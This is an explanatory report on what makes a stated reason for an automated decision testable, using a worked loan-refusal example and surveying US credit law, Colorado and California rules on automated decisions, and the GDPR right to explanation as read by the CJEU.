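# Testable reasons for automated decisions, and how vague justification defeats them

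## What makes a reason for a decision testable?

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person or a request, or largely determines through a score, ranking or recommendation. Lenders use such software to approve or refuse loans, employers to sort job applications, and schools to identify students who may have cheated. The deployer is the organisation that uses the software this way and owes the person an explanation of the result.

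Most of these systems estimate something that nobody can observe yet. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, set out the steps for a loan. The bank wants to know whether an applicant will repay. It cannot know, so it collects facts that tend to go with repayment, such as her age, her salary and how much of her available credit she already uses, and a model trained on past data turns those facts into a probability. The bank also picks a threshold, which fixes how much risk of a bad loan it will bear. Write x for the facts on record, p(x) for the model's estimate and τ for the threshold, and the decision is short:

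approve if p(x) > τ, otherwise refuse.

A decision can be mistaken because the record contains wrong facts or because the model estimates badly. Even with correct facts and a good estimate, a lender will sometimes turn away a person who would have repaid.

A person on the wrong side of the decision threshold τ will usually want to know why. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wrote that she might use the answer to understand the decision, contest it, or work out what to change to get a better one next time. Freiesleben and colleagues note that someone who contests a refusal presumes that the bank misjudged her, whereas someone who looks for recourse (a change she can make that would lead to a different decision) presumes that it judged her correctly. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of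 Contestability*, add that contesting is adversarial. The deployer may well prefer that nobody finds the error. Legislators in some places have taken up the demand for reasons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) covers both the specific reasons that United States law requires when a lender refuses credit and the disputed right to an explanation in Europe.

An untrue reason is useless for all three purposes. She misunderstands the decision, contests the wrong thing, or spends a year paying off a debt that didn't affect the outcome. The reason the deployer states therefore needs to match the actual reason, meaning the facts and rules that produced the decision. She can find out whether it does only if some evidence could show a mismatch. A stated reason is testable if somebody could obtain evidence that would show it to be false, and vague if it is too general for any obtainable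 evidence to do so.

### One refusal in four wordings

Suppose that a woman with an income of $3,000 a month applies for a loan and the lender's software refuses her. On the lender's records she pays $1,380 a month towards existing debts. These figures, and all others about her below, are invented. The lender might explain itself in any of four ways:

1. "You did not meet our criteria."
2. "We refused your application because of information in your credit file."
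3. "Your debt is too high for your income."
4. "Your debt payments were 46% of your income, our limit is 40%, and at 40% you would have been approved."

These wordings differ in falsifiability, which the philosopher of science Karl Popper proposed in 1934 as the mark of a scientific statement. A statement is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. For example, "it will rain in Leeds on Tuesday" is falsifiable, but "it will rain somewhere, some day" is not. Many falsifiable statements are true.

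Researchers who study how models work have recently asked the same of their own explanations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) holds that a claim about a model must be disprovable in principle before anyone can rely on it to correct errors, and it takes up Leavitt and Morcos's warning against explanations that merely redescribe what the model did. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) makes the same demand on practical grounds, since nobody can set a benchmark for the correctness of explanations without criteria for falsifying them. A refused applicant needs a somewhat stricter standard than Popper's, because evidence against the stated reason helps her only if she, or an auditor or court acting for her, can get it.

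A reason for a decision is testable if the person affected could produce evidence to show that it is wrong. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant by writing "you did not meet our criteria". She can't contradict this with her payslips or a spotless credit history, because she doesn't know what the criteria are. The sentence is also very probably true, but it only restates the refusal, since a lender that refuses someone has almost by definition found that she fell short of something. Testability depends on the evidence within reach as well as on the wording. If the lender had published its criteria, the same sentence would be testable, because the applicant could show that she met every item.

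"Information in your credit file" is a slight improvement. It points to a document and rules out a refusal based on, for example, the job title in her application form. But if she gets the file and finds three late payments and a closed account, she cannot tell which of these, if either, led to the refusal. Wachter and colleagues point out that a person who does not know which records counted has to check them all, and that there may be tens of thousands.

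A lender that gives the reason "debt too high for your income" is making a claim about two quantities, which an applicant with no debts could dispute immediately. Wachter and colleagues think a refusal attributed to low income is already useful in this way, because the applicant can object that the lender's data about her finances are inaccurate or incomplete. But "too high" leaves out the limit. Suppose the lender calculates her debt payments as 46% of her income because its records still include a car loan of $240 a month that she has paid off. Her real payments are $1,140 a month, or 38% of her income, which is within the limit. She may never discover this, because "too high" could describe either percentage. If the lender told her the limit, she could check her own payments against it.

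### Four claims in one sentence

The wording with the figures contains four claims:

- the fact about the person: her debt payments were 46% of her income;
- the rule: the lender refuses applicants whose payments exceed 40%;
- the link: this fact, under this rule, produced the refusal;
- the counterfactual: with payments at 40% and nothing else changed, the lender would have approved her.

The division is this report's own. It is useful because one claim can be false while others are true, and because different people hold the evidence for different claims.

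The applicant is best placed to check the fact. Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage over her debt-to-income ratio, but the ratio is wrong because of a clerical slip, a faulty formula or outdated data. Freiesleben and colleagues mention duplicate entries in a credit history and public records that belong to someone else with the same name. Finding such an error does not always help the applicant. If her true ratio is 44%, the lender was wrong about her, but the refusal stands. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, an error is a ground for reversal when the same model would decide the other way on the correct facts. The lender can hardly reply that its own model is unreliable. The applicant also does not have to prove her whole case at the outset. Huang and Grote ask her only for enough evidence to start a review, which means showing a serious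 possibility of error, and not for enough to overturn the decision.

She cannot check the rule on her own. Evidence against it would have to come from the lender's written policy or the files of people the lender approved at 45%.

A true fact and a real rule are not enough, because the lender must also have used them to make the decision. If her debt ratio is 46% and the limit is 40%, but the software rejected her at an earlier step because of her postcode, then it never applied the debt rule. The lender has told her the truth about her debts and its policy, but her debts had nothing to do with the refusal. Showing this would require a record of what the software did as it ran.

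A counterfactual states what the decision would have been if a named fact had been different. Wachter and colleagues proposed that deployers give people such statements as explanations. In their example, a loan applicant with an annual income of £30,000 is told she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. As they define it, a counterfactual explanation states that the system returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score if those variables had had different values and all others had stayed the same.

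A computer can find such statements by search. It looks for an altered record x′ that brings the model's output f(x′) close to the desired output y′ and yet stays near the person's actual record x, by minimising

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here d measures the distance between the two records, and λ is a weight that the search increases until the output is close enough to the target. For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the change in each variable, divided by how much that variable typically varies across people. This tends to make the search alter only one or two facts, so the result fits in a sentence a layperson can follow. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to explain the inside of the model. Anyone with access to the system can easily test the result by setting the ratio to 40%, running the application again and checking the output.

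A counterfactual can be false even when the other three claims are true. If the lender also requires two years in the same job, and the applicant started hers last spring, the lender would have refused her at 40% too.

Many systems, by contrast, have no debt limit, only a score and the threshold τ. If her ratio were 40%, her score might rise above τ, in which case the lender can truthfully tell her that it would have approved her at 40%. But 40% is the cutoff only for her, given everything else on her record, and an applicant with a longer credit history might pass at 46%. A lender that writes "our limit is 40%" has therefore stated a rule that does not exist, even though the counterfactual attached to it is true.

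A true counterfactual also doesn't settle whether the refusal was right. Suppose the lender would have approved her at 45.9%. That looks arbitrary, and may be. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if two people so alike ought to get the same answer, the system must be wrong about one of them or someone similar. But it may be wrong about the imagined applicant at 45.9% and right about the real one.

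### Plausible and faithful

Testable reasons can be false, as the postcode case shows, and false ones can be very persuasive. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language-processing software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Their example is a system with a second component that learns to write explanations from ones written by people. The explanations it writes will resemble what a person would say, but nothing ensures that they reflect what the deciding component did.

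"Your debt is too high for your income" is a very plausible reason for refusing a loan, because people expect lenders to care about debt. An applicant who has debts will probably accept it, whether or not those debts affected the decision.

Jacovi and Goldberg suspect that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They argue that people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation.

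An applicant who knows that a stated reason is false about her still can't tell whether it is faithful to the decision. If a lender blames her debts and she has none, its record may contain another person's debts, in which case the lender has faithfully reported what its software did with bad data. Wachter and colleagues make a related point about counterfactuals, which describe what a decision depended on but don't guarantee that the underlying beliefs match reality.

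Faithfulness also comes in degrees. If a lender applies only one debt rule, the stated reason can match the actual reason exactly. An explanation of a large model is an approximation that loses information, and for some inputs it will differ from what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and would rather researchers ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input.

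Testability and faithfulness should therefore be treated as separate requirements. *Position* (2026) offers a checklist for research papers on explaining models, which lists falsifiable claims and faithfulness to the model's behaviour as separate items. "You did not meet our criteria" is minimally faithful, but no evidence could disprove it. If a lender cites debt for a refusal that was based on postcode, the reason is unfaithful, but somebody with the right records could show that it is false. For the person refused, this false but testable reason may be better than the vague one, provided that somebody tests it.

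### Three ways for a reason to fail

Some reasons are too vague to test, such as those that mention only the lender's criteria or the applicant's credit file. A lender can give such a reason without lying, but the applicant has nothing specific to check.

Some reasons are true but incomplete. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant because of her debts and her short time in her job, but mentions only the debts. The stated reason may be accurate, yet she could pay down the debts and still be refused. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) observe in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that counterfactual explanations and the "principal reasons" of United States credit law both pick out the features that seem most relevant and withhold the rest.

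A deployer's explanation can leave out the factor that matters most. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict first-year law-school grades from earlier grades, an entrance-test score and race. Models trained on this data are known to pick up a bias against black students. For each of five students, they computed a counterfactual, the changes that would have brought the predicted grade to the average. For one white student with a below-average prediction, the only change was a test score of 34.9 instead of 18.3. For the two black students, the counterfactual changed both the test score and their race, to white. Someone who saw only the white student's explanation could not have told that the network used race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves a protected attribute unchanged is no evidence that the attribute was irrelevant.

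A reason can also be specific and false. More detail fixes a reason that is too vague, but it doesn't prevent false ones, since "46%" is as easy to write as "too high". If the reason is wrong about the applicant, as with the car loan she has already repaid, she can catch the error with a bank statement. She has much less to go on if it is wrong about how the decision was made. If her ratio really is 46% but the decision was based on her postcode, she will find that the figure is correct, and checking it won't reveal that the postcode was the real reason.

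## What must a company in the United States tell someone it refuses?

A lender that turns down an application for credit must give specific reasons, but an employer or landlord usually has to say much less. If an employer or landlord relied on a report from a credit bureau or background-check company, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to identify that company and tell the applicant how to get the report and dispute it. If it used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the main factors behind it. It does not have to explain its own decision. Colorado and California have written rules, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, that require more when software makes or shapes the decision.

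### What lenders must write

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, also requires lenders to send an adverse action notice when they refuse credit or make its terms worse. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B. Under Section 1002.9, a lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The lender can include its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them.

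The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Under Regulation B, it is insufficient for a lender to say that it applied its internal standards or policies, or that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score on its scoring system. So a lender cannot lawfully answer the woman with the $3,000 income by writing "you did not meet our criteria". "Information in your credit file" is also insufficient. Under the official commentary, which the CFPB publishes with the regulation, a lender that refuses someone over late payments has to cite the late payments, not just the report in which it found them.

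The reason "Your debt is too high for your income" would satisfy Regulation B. The CFPB's sample form includes an almost identical one, "excessive obligations in relation to income". Under the commentary, lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so they can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Regulation B doesn't require the lender to reveal that it calculated her payments as 46% of her income, or that its limit is 40%. The notice would point her to her debts, but she couldn't tell whether the repaid car loan had made the difference.

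The commentary is stricter about accuracy than about detail. The stated reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must include every principal factor, even if the applicant would not see why it matters, and the commentary gives the age of a car as an example. A lender that first scores applications and then has staff assess the ones that pass must take its reasons from the stage the applicant failed. By the same logic, if the software rejected the woman because of her postcode before it applied the debt rule, a notice that cites her debts breaks the law, even though her debts exceed the limit.

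A company does not have to give a fixed number of reasons. The commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help, so an applicant may learn only some of the reasons she was refused.

A lender also has to work out which reasons are the principal ones. Traditional credit scores come from scorecards, which award points for each factor and add them up. The commentary accepts two methods for these, and any other method that gives substantially similar results. Both methods look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average. One uses the average among applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average among all applicants. Suppose that the pass mark is 100 and that the scorecard has three factors, with these invented figures:

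| Factor | Her points | Average, applicants who just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 20 | 35 | 30 |
| Time in job | 15 | 25 | 35 |
| Credit history | 40 | 42 | 45 |

Compared with the applicants who just passed, she lost the most points on debt (15) and fewer on time in her job (10), but compared with all applicants, she lost the most on time in her job (20) and fewer on debt (10). The lender may lawfully put either reason first, so the order of reasons in even an honest notice can depend on a choice of comparison that the applicant never sees.

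### Models too complex to explain

This arithmetic suits a scorecard, where each factor earns its own points. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of inputs, and the effect of one can depend on the values of the others. In Circular 2022-03, published in May 2022, the CFPB concluded that lenders must give their specific reasons for refusing someone even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. A lender cannot defend itself by saying that it does not understand its own methods. Some lenders use a separate program after the decision to estimate which inputs mattered most. The CFPB warned that these estimates only approximate the model, and that a lender must be able to check their accuracy.

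In Circular 2023-03, issued in September 2023, the CFPB wrote that a lender using the sample form, which has a list of reasons to tick, may not simply tick the closest one. If a lender's algorithm refuses an applicant because of her profession, the lender probably could not lawfully give "insufficient projected income" as the reason. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of how she spends her money, it would probably have to describe the spending, since "purchasing history" is too general.

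The CFPB withdrew Circular 2022-03 in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The withdrawal left lenders' duties unchanged, because neither circular created any. Both explained a regulation that still requires specific, principal and accurate reasons and has no exception for complicated software. Under the commentary itself, a lender does not comply by ticking the closest reason on the sample form if it never used that factor. But the withdrawal did remove the agency's standing public statement that complexity is no excuse. A lender that cannot explain a refusal might now argue that its best estimate of the reasons is enough, and a court would have to decide from the text of the regulation.

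### Two federal rules that make outside checking harder

The CFPB issued two rules in 2026 that kept the duty to give reasons but removed ways for outsiders to check lenders. In April it amended Regulation B to end liability for unintended discriminatory effects. Suppose a lender's model gives weight to postcodes and so unintentionally refuses far more black applicants than white applicants with similar finances. Before the amendment, a challenger could start from the pattern of refusals, and the lender then had to show that its policy met a legitimate business need. Now the challenger has to show that the lender treated people differently because of their race. The same statistics may help prove that, but the lender no longer has to justify its model in response to them. An applicant could not have found the pattern in her own refusal notice, which might truthfully cite her length of residence.

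The other rule, in May, concerned small businesses. The CFPB had planned since 2023 to collect data on their loan applications, including the lender's reasons for each denial and the race and sex of the owners. The rule dropped the denial reasons. Researchers could have used them to check whether a lender blames "cash flow" more often when it refuses businesses owned by women, or whether it gives nearly everyone the same reason. As it is, only the lender and the applicant see the stated reason, and the applicant has nothing to compare it with.

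### Colorado's Act does not mention reasons

Colorado has taken the opposite approach in *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, which covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It applies when software "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the software's output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor.

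If the decision goes against the person, the company has 30 days to send her a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it. It must also tell her how to request more information about the software and the data it used, and how to exercise her rights. She can ask the company to correct inaccurate data and to have a human reconsider the decision. The company must allow human reconsideration where this is "commercially reasonable".

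None of this requires a company to give reasons. An employer could write: "We did not select you for interview. Software ranked the applications, and a recruiter reviewed the ranking." That describes the decision and the software's role, but the applicant still doesn't know what counted against her. The Colorado General Assembly left the exact contents of the notice to rules that the state's attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. Colorado's much-discussed ban on vague reasons comes from a draft of those rules.

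### The August draft, clause by clause

The first draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* appeared on 11 August 2026. Rule 6.4 would require companies to describe the principal reasons "with specificity" and prohibit language that is "overly broad or vague". As in Regulation B, citing the company's internal standards or policies would not be enough.

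But the draft required little detail. A company could comply by citing an applicant's "credit score and length of employment", or even just her "health condition information". She couldn't tell from the latter phrase which condition mattered, or whether the company had somebody else's medical records.

Other clauses also required the company to identify any inference that a principal reason rested on, and the personal data behind that inference. For example, an employer that rejected someone because of the socioeconomic status it inferred from her job history and location would have to tell her so. Many applicants would never have guessed that an employer was making such an inference, and the disclosure lets them object to it even if every underlying fact is correct.

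If a principal reason was based on a score, the company had to disclose the score. In the Colorado Department of Law's example, a landlord charges a tenant a deposit of two months' rent instead of one because software scored her 82 out of 100 for the likelihood of property damage. The notice has to state the score and explain that it came from her rental history and credit score. She can then check both and, after correcting any mistake, ask whether the score has changed. But she still doesn't know what score would have qualified her for the lower deposit.

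The draft also covered factors that lead to automatic denial. In its most testable example, an organisation that gives grants to home buyers refuses an applicant because her income is above the program's limit of $75,000. It tells her the limit and that exceeding it means automatic denial. If she earns $71,000, she can prove the organisation wrong with a payslip or tax return. A company that refused someone because information was missing had to tell them what to supply, but it didn't have to accept the information until they asked for a human review.

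Under the strictest clauses, a company would not comply if it could not explain how its software influenced the decision or used the person's data, or if it could not accurately explain the principal reasons. The CFPB had taken much the same position in guidance it later withdrew, and Colorado was proposing to make a similar position binding for jobs, housing and other fields. National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026) pointed employers to this requirement and suggested that those already using such software make sure they understand it before the law takes effect.

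Most companies buy such software, so they depend on the developer for the explanation. The Act requires developers to supply the information companies reasonably need for their notices. A developer can still withhold trade secrets. The company that uses the software can too, but it must tell the person that it is withholding something.

A clause about inability to explain works best against a company that admits it has no explanation. A company whose explanation is plausible but false may well believe that it complies, and somebody else would have to discover that the explanation is false. The Act gives the refused person no right to sue, leaves enforcement to the attorney general, and allows companies a chance to cure violations. She would have to interest the attorney general's office in her case, and the evidence would be in records that the company must keep for three years.

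Colorado's August draft would have added little to the reasons that lenders must already give loan applicants. A lender that sent a proper Regulation B notice would only have had to add the information about its software and the applicant's rights. The draft would have mattered more for decisions that Regulation B does not cover, such as a landlord's decision about a deposit or an employer's decision about a promotion.

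### Did the duty to give reasons survive?

The Colorado Department of Law issued a revised draft on 6 October, and published accounts of it conflict. According to a legal alert on Mondaq (2026), the Department removed the explicit duty to disclose principal reasons, though it left the phrase "principal reasons" in several examples. But National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) says employers' notices must give the principal reasons, along with any score or inference used and the data behind it.

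The account on Mondaq is probably the better guide, because it compares the two drafts directly and identifies what changed. The Act may explain the removal, since its list of topics that the rules may cover includes the types and sources of data and how to describe the software's role, but not reasons. However, the list is not exhaustive, and in August the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) had presented principal reasons as part of the notice's purpose.

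Even if the duty disappeared from the notice, a person could get some of the same information by asking. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, objected that the October draft classed a person's final score, rank or classification as personal data, which a company must hand over on request. The two drafts compare as follows:

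| | 11 August draft | 6 October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Principal reasons | Required, with a ban on vague language | Removed as a separate duty (Mondaq); still required (National Law Review) |
| The person's score | In the notice, if it was a principal reason | On request (Crenshaw); also in the notice (National Law Review) |
| Sources of data | By name, on request | By name, on request |
| Answer to a request about the software | At once online or by phone, ten business days by mail or email | 15 days |
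| Software's influence on the decision | No presumption | Presumed, in many cases, if the decision-maker saw the output and the decision agreed with it |

The Department adopted final rules on 19 November. National Law Review's summary, *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), lists notices within 30 days, correction of data, and human review, but no duty to state principal reasons. It reports that a company that declines a human review as commercially unreasonable must support that claim with specific evidence. A person whose notice explains little may therefore learn more by requesting a review, if only because the reviewer must examine the evidence in her case and not defer to the software.

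The Act may not be enforceable when it takes effect. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, is challenging it in federal court in *xAI v. Weiser*. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted to ask the court to block the Act, and the attorney general cannot enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Companies would still have a legal duty to comply in the meantime.

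### Objections to Colorado's rules

Businesses objected to the rules' cost and timing. Crenshaw complained that the Department had published no estimate of compliance costs, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The Department had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw replied that such a promise does not bind later enforcement decisions and that nobody had defined the phrase. The complaint about timing is reasonable, since the Department adopted the rules only six weeks before the Act's effective date. The court order gives companies extra time, but they cannot know how much.

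Crenshaw also objected to the October draft's presumption that software influenced any decision that agreed with its output. A trained recruiter might read the whole file and independently reach the same conclusion as the software. Crenshaw argued that presuming influence in such a case would mistake correlation for causation.

This is a fair description of what the presumption does, but the company can rebut the presumption. According to the Mondaq alert, it can do so by showing that the recruiter independently analysed substantial evidence, or had the expertise and authority to decide otherwise. Only the company has the evidence to show this. A rejected applicant cannot know how long the recruiter spent on her file, so she would nearly always fail if she had to prove the software's influence. At the public hearing on 26 October, some speakers wanted a standard based on actual reliance on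 the software, and others supported the presumption, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026).

The adopted rules seem to keep a broad test. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) describes a manager who reviews a software ranking and mainly interviews the applicants at the top. The ranking may count as a material influence even though the manager makes the final choice.

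The Chamber also asked for an exemption for software that applies fixed criteria set by people, such as an income cutoff. Crenshaw reasoned that such software exercises no discretion. Even if that is true, decisions based on cutoffs are the easiest to explain and test. Under the exemption, the grant program would not have had to tell its applicant about the $75,000 limit, even though it could do so in one sentence.

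The Act requires companies to disclose the "types, categories, and sources" of personal data, and the dispute is over what "sources" means. In the October draft, it meant the name of each data broker, court, school or employer that supplied the data, including suppliers further up the chain. Crenshaw argued that the Act would not need to mention categories if companies had to name every source, and that tracing each one may be impossible for a company that makes many decisions. The Chamber proposed that companies disclose categories of source instead, such as "public records".

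This reading has its own problem, since the word "sources" would add little. It would also hamper the person who most needs the disclosure. If a landlord's software used the court record of someone else with her name, she needs to know which court or data broker to contact. Under the Chamber's fallback proposal, the company would name only the supplier that gave it the data directly, which would at least give her a place to start.

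Crenshaw warned that people could use scores to reverse-engineer a company's model, and recommended that companies disclose the categories of data behind a score but keep the score private. A single score reveals very little about a model. The risk is more serious if someone collects thousands of scores along with the applicants' data, or if fraudsters submit invented applications and watch how the score changes.

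Disclosing only categories, though, would leave people with very little to check. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, argued this in a comment to the Department in October, summarised in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. An applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information" does not know what to investigate. If she learns that she was refused because the employer's records showed four months of relevant experience and the job required twelve, she can correct the record, dispute what counts as relevant, or question whether the employer applied the requirement properly. Thornhill also asked the Department to separate the factors that produced the software's output from the employer's reasons for acting on it. A recruiter might reject a low-scoring applicant because of the score or because the job had been filled, and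 these reasons call for different objections.

Legal 500 reports that financial firms at the hearing feared duplicate or conflicting duties under Colorado's rules and the two federal credit laws, and supported an exemption for consumer reports. The Act already lets a lender send a single notice if it meets both the state and federal requirements. Consumer advocates at the hearing cautioned against weakening people's protections. The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay together asked for stronger rules.

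### California's narrower scope

California's rules on automated decisions cover fewer companies and fewer decisions than Colorado's Act. They are part of the state's privacy law. They apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million or personal information on 100,000 consumers or households (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Colorado's Act has no such minimum. California's rules also leave out insurance and public benefits.

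The California and Colorado rules differ most in how large a role software must play in a decision before they apply. California's rules cover software only if it substantially replaces human judgment. A decision falls outside them if a person who understands the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. A company could therefore avoid the rules by adding such a reviewer, even one who nearly always agrees with the software. In Colorado, the same company would probably still owe the applicant a notice.

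When California's rules do apply, an applicant can learn more about how the software reached its result. On request, a business must disclose the software's purpose, how it processed the person's information, including the parameters and the specific output, and how the business used that output. It must also offer either a way to opt out of the automated decision or an appeal to a human who can overturn it, with exceptions for some hiring and admissions tools. But California requires the detailed notice before the decision, so an applicant who is refused has to ask for this information. Colorado requires companies to write to her within 30 days, even if she doesn't ask.

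## What explanation does European law require?

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, a person can require a company to explain a serious decision that software made about her on its own. Lawyers argued for years over whether this right existed. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) confirmed it in February 2025, and its interpretations of EU law bind national courts. The newer AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a human decides with the help of software, but people probably cannot use it before December 2027.

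### Two articles and a long argument

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. One of the GDPR's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Companies can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. A company that relies on the contract or on her consent must let her give her point of view, ask for a human to intervene, and contest the decision.

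Article 15 lets people ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. Under paragraph 1(h), someone subject to an automated decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The organisation normally has a month to answer.

Neither article contains the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71 of the preamble, according to which people should be able to obtain an explanation of the decision. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create rights by themselves. Goodman and Flaxman argued that the GDPR would nevertheless create a right to explanation in practice. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disagreed in a 2017 paper, arguing that Article 15 covers how a system works in general, not why it reached a particular result. The text gave them some support, because Articles 13 and 14 use the same phrase about "logic" for information that companies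 must give people around the time they collect the data, when there may be no decision to explain yet. Selbst and Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights.

Suppose the woman with the $3,000 income had applied to a European lender. If Article 15 covered only the system in general, the lender could tell her that it scores applicants on their debts, income and time in their job. If the article covers individual decisions, the lender has to tell her how it decided to refuse her.

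### When a credit score counts as a decision

Many lenders buy scores from credit agencies, which makes it unclear who owes the explanation. In the CJEU's *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the German agency SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its clients made the decisions. The German court hearing her case saw that, if that were right, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score and the lender would not have the information to do so.

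The CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court, banks in this case refused almost everyone whose score was too low. The credit agency owes an explanation if its score determined the result, even if a bank employee formally made the final choice.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order in court, claiming that its method was a trade secret and that it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

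The company had told her only her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score made the refusal harder to understand, because it indicated that her credit was very good, yet the operator had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken Article 15, or had at least failed to explain properly why it could not provide the information. The company disclosed nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city decided that the company had already done enough. She challenged this at the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert listed:

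- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value (for example, if everyone aged 25 to 34 gets the same number of points).

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check that all this was true. Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) described the proposed check in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the independent opinion he gave the CJEU before it ruled. Dun & Bradstreet would have to supply at least 25 comparable assessments from around the same time, calculated under the same rule and not anonymised. CK, or someone helping her, could then put each person's data into the formula and see whether it produced that person's score. If the company had invented a formula to justify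 refusing her, it would probably not produce the other people's scores.

The Vienna court suspected that the information CK had received was false, and asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

### "Procedure and principles actually applied"

On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result. CK can require Dun & Bradstreet to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" when it used her data to assess her.

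The judges reached this partly by comparing translations. The English text has "meaningful" where the Dutch has a word for "useful" and the Romanian has one for "relevant", and the judges decided that the information should be all three. They took "procedure" and "principles" from the Czech and Polish texts, which have those words where the English has "logic". They also relied on the purpose of the right, since a person who does not understand the reasons for a decision cannot properly contest it.

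The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must accurately describe how the decision was made, much as Regulation B requires of American lenders. A lender whose software refused someone because of her postcode cannot satisfy Article 15 by describing its debt rule.

A company cannot comply by just handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because the judges considered neither concise and intelligible enough. A formula with 400 terms may be accurate, and a statistician could test it, but most people would learn nothing from it. A company also cannot refuse to explain because its system is complex. The CFPB once took the same position.

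The judges left the Vienna court to decide what explanation CK should get, but suggested that it could be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual, so the company could comply without revealing its formula.

But the judges did not specify which facts the company should vary. Suppose that a higher income would have changed CK's result, and so would a different address. The company could truthfully mention the income and leave out the address. This would probably break the rule, because the judges also required an explanation from which she can understand which of her data the company used. (The court's press release, the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", but it is not binding.)

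Richard de la Tour had recommended more detail. He thought a company should describe its method, the criteria it considered and the weight of each. The judges did not adopt this list. Weights alone would not have helped CK much anyway, because she already had a statement about "equal weighting" that did not explain why she was refused.

### Must she be able to check the explanation?

The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be extensive enough for CK to check whether the decision was really based on it. It feared that the right would otherwise be useless, because any company could give a false explanation. Richard de la Tour agreed. In his opinion, she had to be able to verify an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result.

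The CJEU did not include this requirement in its ruling. Its answer deals with three narrower problems:

- If CK wants to know whether her personal data are correct, she can ask for them under the general right of access in Article 15.
- If Dun & Bradstreet never showed her the profile it made for the phone operator, she can demand that profile under the same right.
- If that profile differs from the result the company gave her, the company must explain how it reached the real one.

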